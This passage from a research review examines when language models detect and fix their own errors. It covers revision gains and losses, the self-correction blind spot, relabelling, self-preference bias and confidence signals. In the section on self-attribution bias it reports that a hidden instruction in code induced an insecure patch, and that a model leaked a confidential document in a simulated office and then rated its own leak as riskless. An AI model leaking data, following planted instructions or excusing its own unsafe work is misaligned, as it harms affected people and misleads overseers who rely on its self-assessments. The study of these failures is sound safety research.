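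But sharpening can also entrench errors. In the version of their method based on reinforcement learning, the ideal result is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(r_self(y | x) / β)

where β controls how closely the new model has to follow the old one. Substituting the logarithm of the probability for r_self turns the right-hand side into π_base(y | x) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. This makes likely responses likelier but never changes their order. Suppose a model gives a treaty's right date a probability of 0.3 and a wrong date 0.7, with only one way of wording each. If β is 1, the new probabilities are in the proportion 0.09 to 0.49, and the right date's share falls to about 16%. For this error, the model's own certainty has no distance at all.

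Song and colleagues saw signs of this when they repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models had approved. The gap fell nearly to zero after two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The smallest of these models also became less likely to give at least one right answer in a large sample. The researchers suggest that the model discarded rare right answers because it couldn't recognise them.

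Combining several methods of checking helped somewhat. Song and colleagues asked the largest Qwen-2 model for a simple verdict, a reasoned verdict and a reasoned score out of ten. Each method alone gained 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points, while keeping only the answers that passed all three gained 3.65. The methods did not all miss the same errors, even though all three used the same weights.

### What happens when models revise their answers

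Choosing among many answers is easier than revising one, because a revision also has to replace whatever it rejects. Early work on intrinsic self-correction reported that models could improve their answers by criticising and rewriting them. In 2023, a team led by Jie Huang (not the team that studied sharpening) challenged this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They found that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks without outside feedback, according to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* by Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026). Ryo Kamoi and colleagues argued in a 2024 survey that researchers had often overstated self-correction by using unfair comparisons or impractical set-ups.

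One problem is that some experiments decide when to ask for a revision by using an answer key, which an ordinary user doesn't have. The model then revises only wrong answers, so it has no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates the two effects. The recovery rate R is the share of wrong answers that a revision makes right, and the harm rate H is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a is the model's accuracy before revision, the change in accuracy is

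Δ = (1 − a) · R − a · H

Revision therefore helps only if a is below R / (R + H). When Llama-3.1-8B revised its answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it corrected 381 of 1,089 wrong answers (R = 35%) and made 44 of 230 right ones wrong (H = 19%). Because it had started with only 17% right, its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. With the same rates, a model that started with 90% right would lose nearly 14 points.

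Part of that gain may come from the test procedure. A score of 17% is very low for this model on school maths, and Zhang warns that limits on response length and rules for extracting the final answer can change the results. Some "corrections" may be right answers that the procedure failed to get from the first response.

The table shows the effect of revision as percentages of all questions. The SAT, BBEH and HLE results come from Stav and colleagues, and the GSM8K and BoolQ results come from Zhang. Solving a SAT problem means finding true-or-false values that satisfy every condition in a logical formula. BBEH contains difficult reasoning tasks, HLE contains expert-level questions, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage.

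| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 65.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH (multiple choice) | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH (multiple choice) | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 85.1 |
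| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 28.9 | 3.3 | 43.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 86.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 92.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 88.2 |

The benefit of checking is clearest on SAT problems. A model can test its answer against each condition in the formula, so it can confirm a right answer as well as reject a wrong one. None of the five models that Stav and colleagues tested changed more than 2.1% of SAT answers from right to wrong.

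On multiple-choice questions, some revision looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% of the HLE questions right at first and 13.5% after revision, a difference too small to be statistically significant. These scores don't show that the model abandoned most of its right answers. It kept only 23% of them, while 12% of its wrong answers became right.

Stav and colleagues also had models play word games. In Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse as a result. Among the BBEH tasks, revision tended to help most where answers were easy to verify. The correlation was 0.65, although other language models had rated how verifiable each task was.

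These comparisons give the revised answer more computation than the first one, and Stav and colleagues didn't test other ways of using the extra computation. Saunders and colleagues found that large models improved their summaries by using their own critiques, but that writing eight new summaries and keeping the one the model judged best worked about as well for roughly the same computation. Revision may therefore improve an answer because the model makes another attempt, even if it hasn't located its mistake.

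Zhang's study covers 29 models with public weights. Accepting every revision reduced accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. On BoolQ, all five wordings of the request to check reduced accuracy on average, and those that pressed the model to change its answer led it to abandon more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. The least harmful wording was an instruction to double-check the answer but change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it.

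A developer can also try to predict which answers are worth revising. Zhang trained small classifiers on features of the first response, such as the model's confidence. With Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer reduced accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only those the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. In other cases the classifier blocked most of the useful corrections. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't establish that every classifier was tested on questions that weren't used in its development. Training such a classifier also requires an answer key, so deciding when to revise depends on outside information even if the revision itself doesn't.

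### Whether stronger models correct fewer of their errors

Strong models are at a disadvantage when they check their answers, even if they are good at correcting errors, because they have so many right answers to spoil. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which Microsoft trained to reason at length, corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers on GSM8K (27%) but spoiled 31 of its 1,220 right ones (2.5%), a net loss of four. A length limit had cut off about half of the model's initial reasoning in this test, so the result may not apply when the model can finish.

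Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, also claims that stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors, and calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. Three older models attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and then tried to correct their errors. DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest, corrected 5 of 30 errors (17%), while GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 (27%) and Claude 3 Haiku 43 of 148 (29%).

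With only 30 errors from the strongest model, this difference could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-Chat runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates. The difference was much larger when Li allowed up to three rounds of checking and solving again. GPT-3.5 then corrected 68% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku 61%, but DeepSeek-Chat only 20%.

Li's explanation is that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding a problem, while weak models make more slips in calculation. The evidence is weak because the models classified their own errors. The explanation is still plausible, since the errors a strong model still makes are on the harder problems. Some of the 30 may also be mistakes in the answer key, which no revision could correct.

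Larger comparisons don't show that stronger models are generally worse at correcting their own errors. Song and colleagues found that checking removed a larger share of the possible errors as models grew. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models' summaries were harder to criticise, but the models' ability to criticise them improved faster. Whether a stronger model corrects more of its errors seems to depend on whether its checking improves as quickly as its answers.

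Li also tested whether the models could detect their own wrong answers. GPT-3.5 flagged 82% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%, yet Claude corrected slightly more. Li suggests Claude corrected errors by solving the problems again, without recognising that its first answers were wrong. The detection rates don't show that GPT-3.5 was the better monitor, because Li didn't measure how often it flagged right answers.

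Even knowing the right answer doesn't always help a model explain its mistake. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, showed small models their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer, and asked them to write a hint that didn't give the answer away. The models then retried the question with the hint. Average accuracy rose by only 4.4%, and longer hints tended to help less. Part of the difficulty may be writing a hint without revealing the answer, but identifying an error and writing useful advice about it are different tasks for these models.

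Models trained to reason at length often check their work before giving an answer, so a second pass may have less left to find. Stav and colleagues suggest this partly explains why Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained little, though it also had little room to improve on some tasks. Such models can still benefit. In Zhang's results, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained 6.5 points on GSM8K, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 7.3 on causal reasoning but lost slightly on GSM8K. Neither study includes the most capable models of autumn 2026, whose balance between recovery and harm may differ.

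### Which errors a second pass can reach

Self-checking works best when the question contains what is needed to test an answer and the model can carry out the test reliably. Logical formulas and sudoku puzzles contain what is needed, and so do summarization tasks, since the model can compare the summary with the original text. But most of the models that Song and colleagues tested could not reliably check sudoku solutions. The model must also leave right answers unchanged, especially if it gets most questions right.

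Factual questions are different because the question doesn't contain the answer. For a given question, anything that the first answer and the critique reveal about the right answer has to come from the weights:

I(T; A, C | Q) ≤ I(T; W | Q)

If the model has learned a treaty's date but failed to recall it, a second pass may recognise the date or work it out from related facts. If the training text contained nothing that bears on the date, the model can still produce a date and a fluent argument for it, but it will be right only by luck, however many times it checks.

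A wrong date in the training text can be worse than a missing one. If the first pass happens to produce the right date, the critic may reject it, and revision then makes the answer worse. Looking the treaty up removes the limit by putting new information in the model's context, as long as the model relies on the source over what it learned in training.

A model that declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge may not do the same when asked to check an answer. *The Future of Facts* found that the smallest version of GPT 5.4 that it tested refused most questions about obscure facts, such as old lottery numbers, but was less ready to decline when asked whether a proposed answer was correct.

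## Judging one's own words as if they were another's

Some errors survive a second pass because the model can't detect them, and others because it doesn't correct them even though it easily could. If a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, most language models point out the mistake. When the same sentence appears in the model's own turn, many of them end the turn without correcting it.

A detached model would treat the two sentences alike. Experimenters test how detached models are by keeping a text the same and changing only who appears to have written it.

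### One error in two places

Ken Tsui, an independent researcher, built *Self-Correction Bench* to separate errors that a model can't correct from errors that it merely doesn't correct. He places the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it. The model continues from there, and Tsui counts how often it reaches the right final answer. The blind spot is

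blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's turn)

or 0 if the model never corrects the user's version. A value of 1 means that the model corrects the error only when it is the user's. Dividing by the success rate on the user's version sets aside errors that were beyond the model anyway.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without special training in reasoning. A model with a blind spot of that size that corrected 80% of the errors in a user's turn would correct about 28% of the same errors in its own turn.

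The benchmark has three sets of problems: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths solutions into which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake, and 448 harder maths solutions containing mistakes that language models actually made. The table gives the average percentage of correct final answers, including a condition in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error.

| Problems | Error in the user's turn | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
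|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School maths | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder maths | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training and no hint about where the error was, so the models could evidently already correct most of these errors. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

The name "blind spot" may overstate what the experiment shows, because some of the difference may come from the model stopping too early rather than judging its own answer favourably. When the error is in the model's own turn, the answer is already complete and the most likely next step is to end the turn, whereas the model has to write a reply when the error is in the user's message. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of the role label from that of the position in the conversation.

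### Where the reluctance comes from

Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training. People who write model answers, or choose between them, prefer polished text without false starts. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the example conversations that developers use to train chat models, and the typical example had none. In two collections of text from models trained to reason at length, the typical example had 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other.

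As a test, he trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on 5,306 examples that included corrections. Its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Almost none of the examples were about maths, yet the share of school maths errors that it corrected in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. A small part of the reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors in that set, where its rate fell from 65.2% to 55.6%.

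Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. The 64.5% figure therefore applies to a type of model that developers of the strongest systems have largely replaced. However, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, still had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Tsui also recorded the activations of two small models at the end of each error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's. The average difference between the two sets is a direction, a list of numbers that an experimenter can add to the activations or subtract from them. Subtracting it while Llama-3.1-8B processed an error in its own turn made the activations more like those for a user's error. On school maths, this raised the share of errors corrected from 1.9% to 25.8%, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. The words in the context stayed the same, so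 the model's representation of the conversational role itself has some influence on whether it objects.

Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction. It seems to work in a different way, perhaps because sentences that begin with "Wait" usually go on to question something.

### Naming an error without changing the answer

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of labels in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning about a problem and let the model continue for two turns. They kept only the problems on which the model failed to correct that step.

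Next they told the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong intermediate result. In one condition, the false claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning. In the others, they also repeated it word for word under another label, such as a user's message, a calculator's output or a memory entry in the system's instructions.

The tests covered 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 problems in each. In 10 combinations, at least one outside label significantly increased how often the model named and rejected the false claim, and the largest gain in each ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine of these results remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the other two combinations, the models already rejected the claim in at least two-thirds of cases without relabelling.

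Chen and colleagues checked the final answers of the two largest open-weight models on maths problems and found that the answers did not become reliably more accurate. The figures are percentages of 30 problems.

| Where the false claim appears | Qwen2.5-72B: rejects the claim | Qwen2.5-72B: right final answer | Llama-3.3-70B: rejects the claim | Llama-3.3-70B: right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
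| Own reasoning only | 16.7 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| Also a user's message | 43.3 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Also a calculator's output | 43.3 | 76.7 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Also a memory entry | 70.0 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 56.7 |

None of the differences in final answers is statistically significant, and with 30 problems only a large one would be. But the table shows that rejecting a false claim and getting the right answer don't always go together. When the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected it, yet still reached the right answer in 70% of cases by working the problem out again without saying so. With the memory label, it nearly always rejected the claim but got fewer answers right.

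Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could check the claim but had no practised way of rejecting a line of their own reasoning. Tests of general warnings support this interpretation. Telling Qwen2.5-72B that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rejection rate from 16.7% to 3.3%. Repeating the false claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate only to 23.3%, so an outside label does more than draw attention to the right line.

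The role label explains only part of the effect. When the researchers put the claim in the system's instructions under a nonsense tag instead of "memory", the model rejected it in 30% of cases, no more often than when they put it in plain brackets with no role (33%). A recognisable source seems to matter at least as much as the role.

Models also don't always question claims labeled as coming from outside, so treating their own words as someone else's helps only if they would have questioned the other source. In a separate test, the researchers planted false claims in problems that the models had solved correctly. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim in 83% of cases when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but in only 3.3% when it appeared in a memory entry. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised the rate for memory entries to 70%.

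### Going easy on one's own code

The main relabelling tests used only false claims, and *Self-Correction Bench* used only wrong answers, so neither shows whether detachment makes a model judge more accurately or only more harshly. A test would also need correct answers to distinguish the two.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with code in *Self-Attribution Bias*. Models wrote patches for reported software bugs, then rated each patch for correctness, and the researchers ran the software's tests to determine which patches worked. In the fresh-context condition, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the same-turn condition, the model wrote and rated the patch in one response. In the later-turn condition, the patch appeared in one of the model's earlier turns, and the user then asked for a rating.

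In a fresh context, the ratings put a working and a failing patch in the wrong order about 1 time in 100 (AUROC 0.99). This rose to about 11 times in 100 in the same turn (0.89) and 8 in a later turn (0.92). The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working patches, so general leniency does not fully explain the change.

In one of their tests, a hidden instruction in the code had led the model to write an insecure patch. The model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Letting a model reason more didn't consistently reduce the bias. This differs from Tsui's result for reasoning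 models, perhaps because a model that corrects mistakes while writing may still judge its final answer too leniently.

Telling the model who had written a patch made little difference to its ratings. Khullar and colleagues kept the patch in a user's message and either said that the model itself had written it, said that another model had, or said nothing about who wrote it. The average ratings differed by no more than about half a point on a ten-point scale. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such statements do matter. Judges gave their own text an average of 5.16 when it was labeled as theirs and 4.60 when it was labeled as someone else's. That difference is also about half a point, so the two studies may disagree more about whether the effect is small than about its size.

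Position alone doesn't explain the bias either. When another model had written the patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even in the same-turn and later-turn formats. A developer who tested a monitor on such patches would miss the problem and get worse monitoring in use. The paper's text describes Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor throughout this comparison, but a caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code, which would change the monitor as well as the author. In a broader and clearer comparison, models rated each other's patches in the later-turn format, and ratings generally rose most when the same model had written the patch.

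### Familiar text

Position has more effect when the model actually wrote the text, so the model must be responding to something in the text itself. Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that it responds to familiarity. A model by construction assigns high probability to its own text, and when acting as a judge it may favour any predictable text.

Models process their own text differently from text by other models. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured the uncertainty of models' next-token predictions. Each of five models made less uncertain predictions when reading its own responses than when reading those of any of the other four. The difference was roughly zero in models with about 2 billion weights and greatest in those with about 70 billion.

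Predictability doesn't fully explain why judges prefer their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only texts that a judge found highly predictable, whoever had written them. On a measure where 1 means no self-preference, the judges still scored 1.48 on programming tasks, but only 1.03 on health questions. On the programming tasks, self-preference was much stronger for outputs the judges identified as their own.

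Yet models are poor at identifying their own text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models which of them had written a passage, and their answers were close to random. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, found that the model could tell its own text from human text. It also seemed able to tell its text from other chat models', but most of this ability vanished when the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length. Its judgements had little relation to how predictable it found each text. As Tsui did for roles, they found a direction in the model's activations, which they could use to make it claim or deny having written almost anything.

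A model may therefore respond to its own text without being able to say that the text is its own. This would explain why hiding the author's name does so little to stop models favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models judging answers to medical questions ranked their own more favourably than outside judges did, even with no names attached. Revealing the names reduced the bias by about 8%. The models also favoured answers from others in their own family about as much. Related models probably have similar ideas of what a good answer looks like, and hiding or revealing names doesn't change those ideas.

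### Real errors under another's name

Most of the errors in these experiments were off-policy, meaning that an experimenter or another model had supplied them. Tsui also tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on their own mistakes. He took their wrong answers from two existing collections and presented each one to the model that had written it, as if it came from a user.

The models had left all these errors uncorrected in their own turn, so the blind-spot formula would always give 1. Tsui instead reports how often a model reached the right answer once the error appeared to be someone else's. The rate was only 4.3% to 10.8%, depending on the collection.

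Llama-3.1-8B, for example, corrected 10.8% of its own factual errors and 9.9% of its errors in one of the maths collections, compared with 65.2% of the errors that GPT-4.1 had inserted in school maths. Part of the difference is due to the real errors coming from harder problems, including some from mathematical olympiads. But when Tsui left out the two hardest sources, the three models still corrected only 10.5% to 12.5%.

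Tsui treats 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. The count leaves out cases where a model noticed the error but couldn't fix it. It may also include cases where the model solved the problem again and happened to get it right without noticing the error. The true share could be higher or lower, but it would have to be several times higher to match the results for inserted errors.

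Khullar and colleagues' AUROC of 0.99 also came from models judging their own patches, but it may not contradict Tsui's result, because the tests differed. Tsui required the right answer, whereas a model can rate a patch poorly without knowing how to fix it. A model could also separate working from failing patches fairly well by giving low ratings whenever the fault to be fixed looked difficult, without finding the mistake in any patch. Khullar and colleagues also tested much larger models. Even so, 0.99 is strong evidence that a capable model can sometimes tell which of its own answers have failed, if it judges them in a fresh context.

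### Why inserted errors are easier to catch

Suppose, for example, that a model knows 95 of the 100 products of two single digits and always gets the other five wrong. An experimenter who changes a product at random will usually pick one of the 95, and the model can catch the error by multiplying again. The model's own errors are all among the other five, where multiplying again gives the same wrong product. A test with inserted errors would suggest that the model catches about 95% of errors, although it catches none of its own.

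Wu, Kapur and colleagues observed something similar in practice in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025). They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights to multiply four-digit numbers and solve small sudokus. In a fifth of the training examples, they inserted one to four false steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. They then gave each model a partial solution that ended in an error and checked whether the model announced the mistake.

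The models usually announced an error when it came from the same program that had made the training errors. They did much worse when it came from a twin model, which had learned from flawless examples and made its own mistakes. On sudoku, a Qwen model announced 94% of the program's errors but only 8% of the twin's. On multiplication, a Gemma model announced 83% of the program's errors and 20% of the twin's. Another Qwen model announced 100% of the program's multiplication errors and 78% of the twin's, but it corrected 99% of the program's and only 40% of the twin's. Models often announced a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again.

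The inserted errors were realistic. For at least 95% of the twin models' multiplication errors, the program produced the same wrong step at least once in 10,000 tries. Wu and colleagues conclude that context matters, because a model's own errors occur where its calculation tends to go wrong, while inserted errors fall anywhere. The models were very small and the two tasks were artificial. The natural errors also came from a twin rather than from the model itself, which might find its own errors harder still.

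Inserted errors are the right choice for Tsui's main question, which is whether models fail to use an ability they have. To test this, he needed errors that the models could correct. But he warns that the 64.5% is specific to this design and doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. The same caution applies to the benefits of "Wait" and relabelling.

### Reluctance and shared error

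A model may fail to correct an error because the error is its own, or because it would not recognize the error in anyone's text. Detachment helps only in the first case. Suppose one of the small models in Tsui's test makes 100 errors and would correct ten of them if they came from a user. With perfect detachment, it would correct those ten but still miss the other 90.

Not all of the 90 are shared errors. Some may be too hard for any monitor to catch, and the model may notice others but be unable to fix them. Finding the shared ones requires a comparison like the one by Jin and colleagues, who found that the models they tested were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors.

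Familiarity might explain that result, since a model can respond to its own text even when it is unlabelled. But the same models usually repeated their errors when their first answers were hidden, which is harder to explain by familiarity because they had no text of their own to recognise or defend.

Relabelling a model's own words as someone else's can still be worthwhile, because it takes almost no extra work and an error the model could have corrected does as much damage as any other. But it should help most with slips, such as a wrong product in the middle of a calculation, and least with false beliefs, such as the wrong date for a treaty.

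## Whether a model has a second signal that can disagree with its answer

To catch its own error without outside help, a language model needs a signal that can point to a different answer from the one it gave. Typists appear to have such a signal, since a typist who hits the wrong key often knows it before she looks at the screen. The process that moved her finger selected the wrong letter, so another process must have registered the right one. Relabelling a model's answer may make the model more likely to object to it, but it can't supply this second signal.

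Neuroscientists have worked out what people need in order to have a second signal that can disagree with their answer. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares three models of how confident someone should be in a choice she has just made.

### Three models of confidence

Suppose someone watches a cloud of dots and has to say whether it is drifting left (d = −1) or right (d = 1). She gets a noisy impression, X_act, which equals d on average. She says "right" if X_act is above zero and "left" otherwise. Her confidence z is the probability that her choice a is correct, given that choice and a quantity X_conf on which she bases her confidence:

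z = P(a = d | X_conf, a)

The three models differ in how X_conf is related to X_act.

In the first-order model, they are the same. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, an impression of 0.5 leads her to say "right" with 73% confidence, and an impression of −0.5 leads her to say "left" with the same confidence. An impression that favoured the other direction would have changed her choice, so her confidence can approach 50% but never fall below it, and she can't conclude that she was wrong.

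In the post-decisional model, more evidence arrives after the choice, so X_conf = X_act + X_new. If she says "right" on an impression of 0.5 and the new evidence is −1.5, the total is −1. The probability that the dots are moving right is now 12%, and she realises her mistake.

In the second-order model, X_act and X_conf are separate impressions of the same dots, and their noise has correlation ρ. When she rates her choice, she knows X_conf and what she chose, but has no direct access to X_act. Suppose ρ is 0.5, she said "right", and X_conf is −1. X_conf alone would make "right" only 12% likely, but her choice is also evidence, since she would probably have said "left" if the dots had been moving left. This raises her confidence to 35%, which is still below 50%, so she can conclude that she probably erred.

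Fleming and Daw point out that she would do the same calculation to rate another person's choice. Detachment is therefore different from distance in their model. She can treat her own choice exactly as she would a stranger's and still miss most of her errors if the noise that distorted her choice also distorted her rating. The table shows this for two impressions that are each correct 84% of the time.

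| Correlation of the noise | Wrong choices that X_conf contradicts | Right choices that X_conf contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A sensible rater concludes that she made an error only when X_conf strongly contradicts her choice, because most of her choices are right. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, simulated raters detect the most errors when X_conf is precise, and none when it becomes identical to the impression behind the choice.

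Experiments on people give the second-order model some support. The model predicts that people rate their choices more accurately when they can take their own response into account. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports this effect in two experiments. The model also predicts lower confidence overall, but this appeared only in the second experiment.

### Why token probabilities can't overrule the answer they chose

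The trivia experiments below used greedy decoding, in which a model always writes the token to which it assigns the highest probability. These token probabilities correspond to X_act. If they are also the model's only source of confidence, the model is a first-order system. It then has no basis for preferring another answer, because it would already have chosen any answer it rated higher.

Fleming and Daw's 50% limit applies only to a choice between two options. A model that assigns probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% to three possible dates for a treaty could report that its answer is probably wrong, though it still couldn't name a better one. Greedy decoding can also miss a model's most probable complete answer, but this matters little for trivia, where answers are very short.

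Research on whether models have anything beyond these probabilities goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022). The paper found that models' ratings of their own answers to factual questions were roughly calibrated, meaning that answers rated 80% likely to be correct were right about 80% of the time. It also estimated whether a model knows the answer to a question at all, separately from its confidence in one particular answer.

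### The token after the answer

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues looked for a second signal inside Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They asked it 7,227 general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The model gave a short answer, then rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a separate pass, the researchers showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. Finally, they asked for a second answer. All the errors were on-policy, meaning the model had made them itself.

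Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model confirmed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, about 755 would be right and 245 wrong:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 755 | 245 | 24.5% |
| Approved | 740 | 167 | 18.4% |
| Flagged | 15 | 78 | 84% |

A flag from this monitor is worth acting on, since about five in six flagged answers are wrong. Its approval is much less useful, because 18.4% of approved answers are still wrong.

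To see where the verdict came from, Kumaran and colleagues examined the activations at the line break after the answer. Because a language model processes each token using only the text before it, these activations can reflect the question and the answer but not the later request for a verdict. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, found that models store a confidence signal at this position and retrieve it when asked for a rating.

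The researchers trained a probe on these activations to predict whether the model would say yes or no. Its AUROC was 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a combination of the stated confidence, the token probabilities and whether the answer was right. Among wrong answers alone, the probe scored 0.958 and the other signals 0.715. The model's yes or no was therefore largely determined before it processed the request for one.

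The figure of 0.986 measures how well the probe predicted the model's verdict, not how well it detected errors, and the model approved two-thirds of its errors. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly the model favoured yes over no, but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

Predicting from activations doesn't show that the model uses them, so the researchers also intervened on them. They measured how well the verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones using d′, which is 0 when there is no separation. Replacing the model's internal representation of the answer with an average over other answers reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations only at the line break, about halfway through the network's layers, recovered about 74% of the loss. Restoring them at the next token recovered nothing, even though a probe could read the verdict there as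 well.

Removing the information at the line break had no effect by itself, because the last token of the answer carried much the same information. Disrupting both the line break and the last token lowered d′ more than disrupting the last token alone. The signal at the line break is therefore enough to support error detection but isn't essential for it.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a second-order architecture. Their main evidence is that token probabilities hardly predicted which of its wrong answers the model would flag (AUROC about 0.5), while its stated confidence predicted this better (about 0.7). A purely first-order system would have only the token probabilities to use in flagging its errors.

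This is good evidence of a signal that differs from the token probabilities. But token probabilities are an imperfect measure of how strongly the model favoured its answer, and part of the difference may arise because they also depend on wording. Stated confidence was also no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.76 for the token probabilities. Comparing two equally accurate signals can still reveal mistakes, but only if the signals are wrong about different answers.

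The second answers are weaker evidence. The model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had approved. In both groups, about a third of the changed answers became right. A first-order system could do something similar by moving to its second most probable answer after a "no". The probe weakly predicted which changes would succeed (AUROC 0.61 in 856 cases), while stated confidence had almost no predictive value.

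Gemma caught another model's errors more often than its own. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote plausible wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions, and Gemma accepted 31% of them, compared with 59% of its own errors on the same set. Like the other inserted errors, most of these were on questions that Gemma could answer correctly.

The main results held for Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, on 3,500 trivia questions. Its d′ was 1.63, close to Gemma's 1.67 on the full set, and the probe's AUROC was 0.961. Gemma did much worse at checking its judgements of how two sentences are logically related. Its d′ was 0.53 on pairs where neither sentence implied or contradicted the other.

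### Being right and standing by an answer

The signal at the line break would give a model some distance if it were independent of the generator's errors and informative about the truth. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) casts doubt on the second condition.

This later study tested eight models. Each model answered a question and, in a separate step, rated its confidence. The model was told only afterwards that it could either commit to its answer or abstain. A fictitious user would see the answer if the model committed, or "I don't know" if it abstained. Kumaran compared how well the rating predicted this decision with how well it predicted whether the answer was right.

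Every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones on every set of questions, by 3 to 26 percentage points, so the decisions carried some information about correctness. But stated confidence predicted whether the model abstained much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

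One possible simple explanation for this is that stated confidence reflects only the chance of being right, and the model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some threshold. Confidence would then predict abstention almost perfectly, but it would predict correctness less well, because some answers that are likely to be right turn out wrong, and vice versa.

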